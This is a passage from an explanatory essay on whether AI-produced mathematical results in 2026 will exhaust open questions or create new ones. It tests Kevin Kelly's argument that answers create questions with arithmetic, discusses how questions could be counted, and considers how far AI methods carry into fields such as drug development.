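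AI might also reduce the number of questions people share. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao warned that even a rumor about someone's work can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve the problem first (quoted in Willison, 2026). This gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions to themselves. Several of Litt's colleagues have told him they no longer discuss unfinished work for this reason. Mathematicians may still have as many ideas as before, but fewer people would hear of them in time to help.

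Other mathematicians are more enthusiastic. Michael Douglas of Harvard told Scientific American that OpenAI's October release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. The independent panel that advised OpenAI on publication took a position between his and Litt's. *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the panel called the release the start of a process and said people need time to fit the results into existing mathematics.

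### Whether answers create more questions

Kevin Kelly, the writer who criticized Kurzweil's countdown chart, contradicts the popular prediction in his essay *The Expansion of Ignorance*. He argues that each scientific answer leads to at least two new questions, so questions multiply faster than answers. He concludes that ignorance, which he defines as the gap between them, grows exponentially.

Kelly's rule gives a weaker result than he claims. Suppose mathematicians start with 100 open questions and every answer leads to exactly two new ones. After 1,000 answers they have 1,100 open questions, and after 10,000 they have 10,100. The number of open questions keeps rising, but in the long run it grows only as fast as the number of answers. For questions to grow at a faster exponential rate, each answer would have to lead to more new questions than the last.

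If each answer leads to half a new question on average, the original 100 questions run out after 200 answers. Whether questions run out depends on whether an answer leads, on average, to more or less than one new question. That number probably depends on how well mathematicians understand the answers, since a mathematician who learns why a theorem is true can ask where else the method works. A proof that nobody reads gives people little to ask about, although a model could still generate questions from it.

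Some results from 2026 have already led to new work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture has inspired further developments. Alpöge's proof also covers a wider family of functions related to Riemann's, but not all of them. He expects the method to extend further, and mathematicians want to find out how it works and how much shorter the proof could be. These examples fit Kelly's view, but nobody has counted the questions that follow a typical result, and a famous theorem probably inspires more questions than most.

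Nobody has measured the overall growth of questions or answers either. OpenAI's release could count as 722 manuscripts or 372 families, and Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Questions are at least as hard to count. One of Epoch AI's problems asks how many colors are needed to color a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. Epoch AI lists it as three conjectures because there are three possible answers. In the same way, mathematicians could split almost any open problem into many narrower ones without learning anything new.

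Existing records also omit much of the relevant evidence. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 entries in Bloom's catalog changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of those problems had been solved years earlier. Because Erdős can't pose new problems, the catalog can only show answers catching up. Litt found that people post fewer questions and fewer answers on MathOverflow, a site for research-level mathematics. Many of them probably ask an AI model instead, and the site's statistics don't include those conversations.

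A better measurement would sample papers at random in the same way each year, list the open questions they state, and check how many have answers five years later. Researchers would also need to judge which questions matter, since many trivial questions could hide a shortage of important ones.

The counts so far don't suggest a shortage of questions. Of the 68 Erdős problems, 51 were still open at the end of October, and four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems will remain open even if the solutions announced this autumn are accepted. OpenAI says its model failed on thousands of other problems.

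### From mathematics to other fields

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a model can test an idea without a laboratory and Lean can reject wrong proofs automatically. In Zvi's article, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Understanding AI also considers the opposite possibility, that this ability does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

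The evidence doesn't yet settle that dispute, but checking answers clearly takes much longer in many other fields. If a model suggested 700 promising drugs in one day, researchers would still need years of trials, and far more than two expert-weeks per drug, to find out which were safe and effective. Many other questions, such as whether a city should build a new railway, have no agreed test of whether an answer is right.

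Understanding may matter less outside mathematics. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain. If a model found an equally good drug and trials confirmed that it worked, patients would benefit even if nobody could explain how. In practical fields, the slow step is more likely to be testing, which depends on laboratories and volunteers as well as computers.
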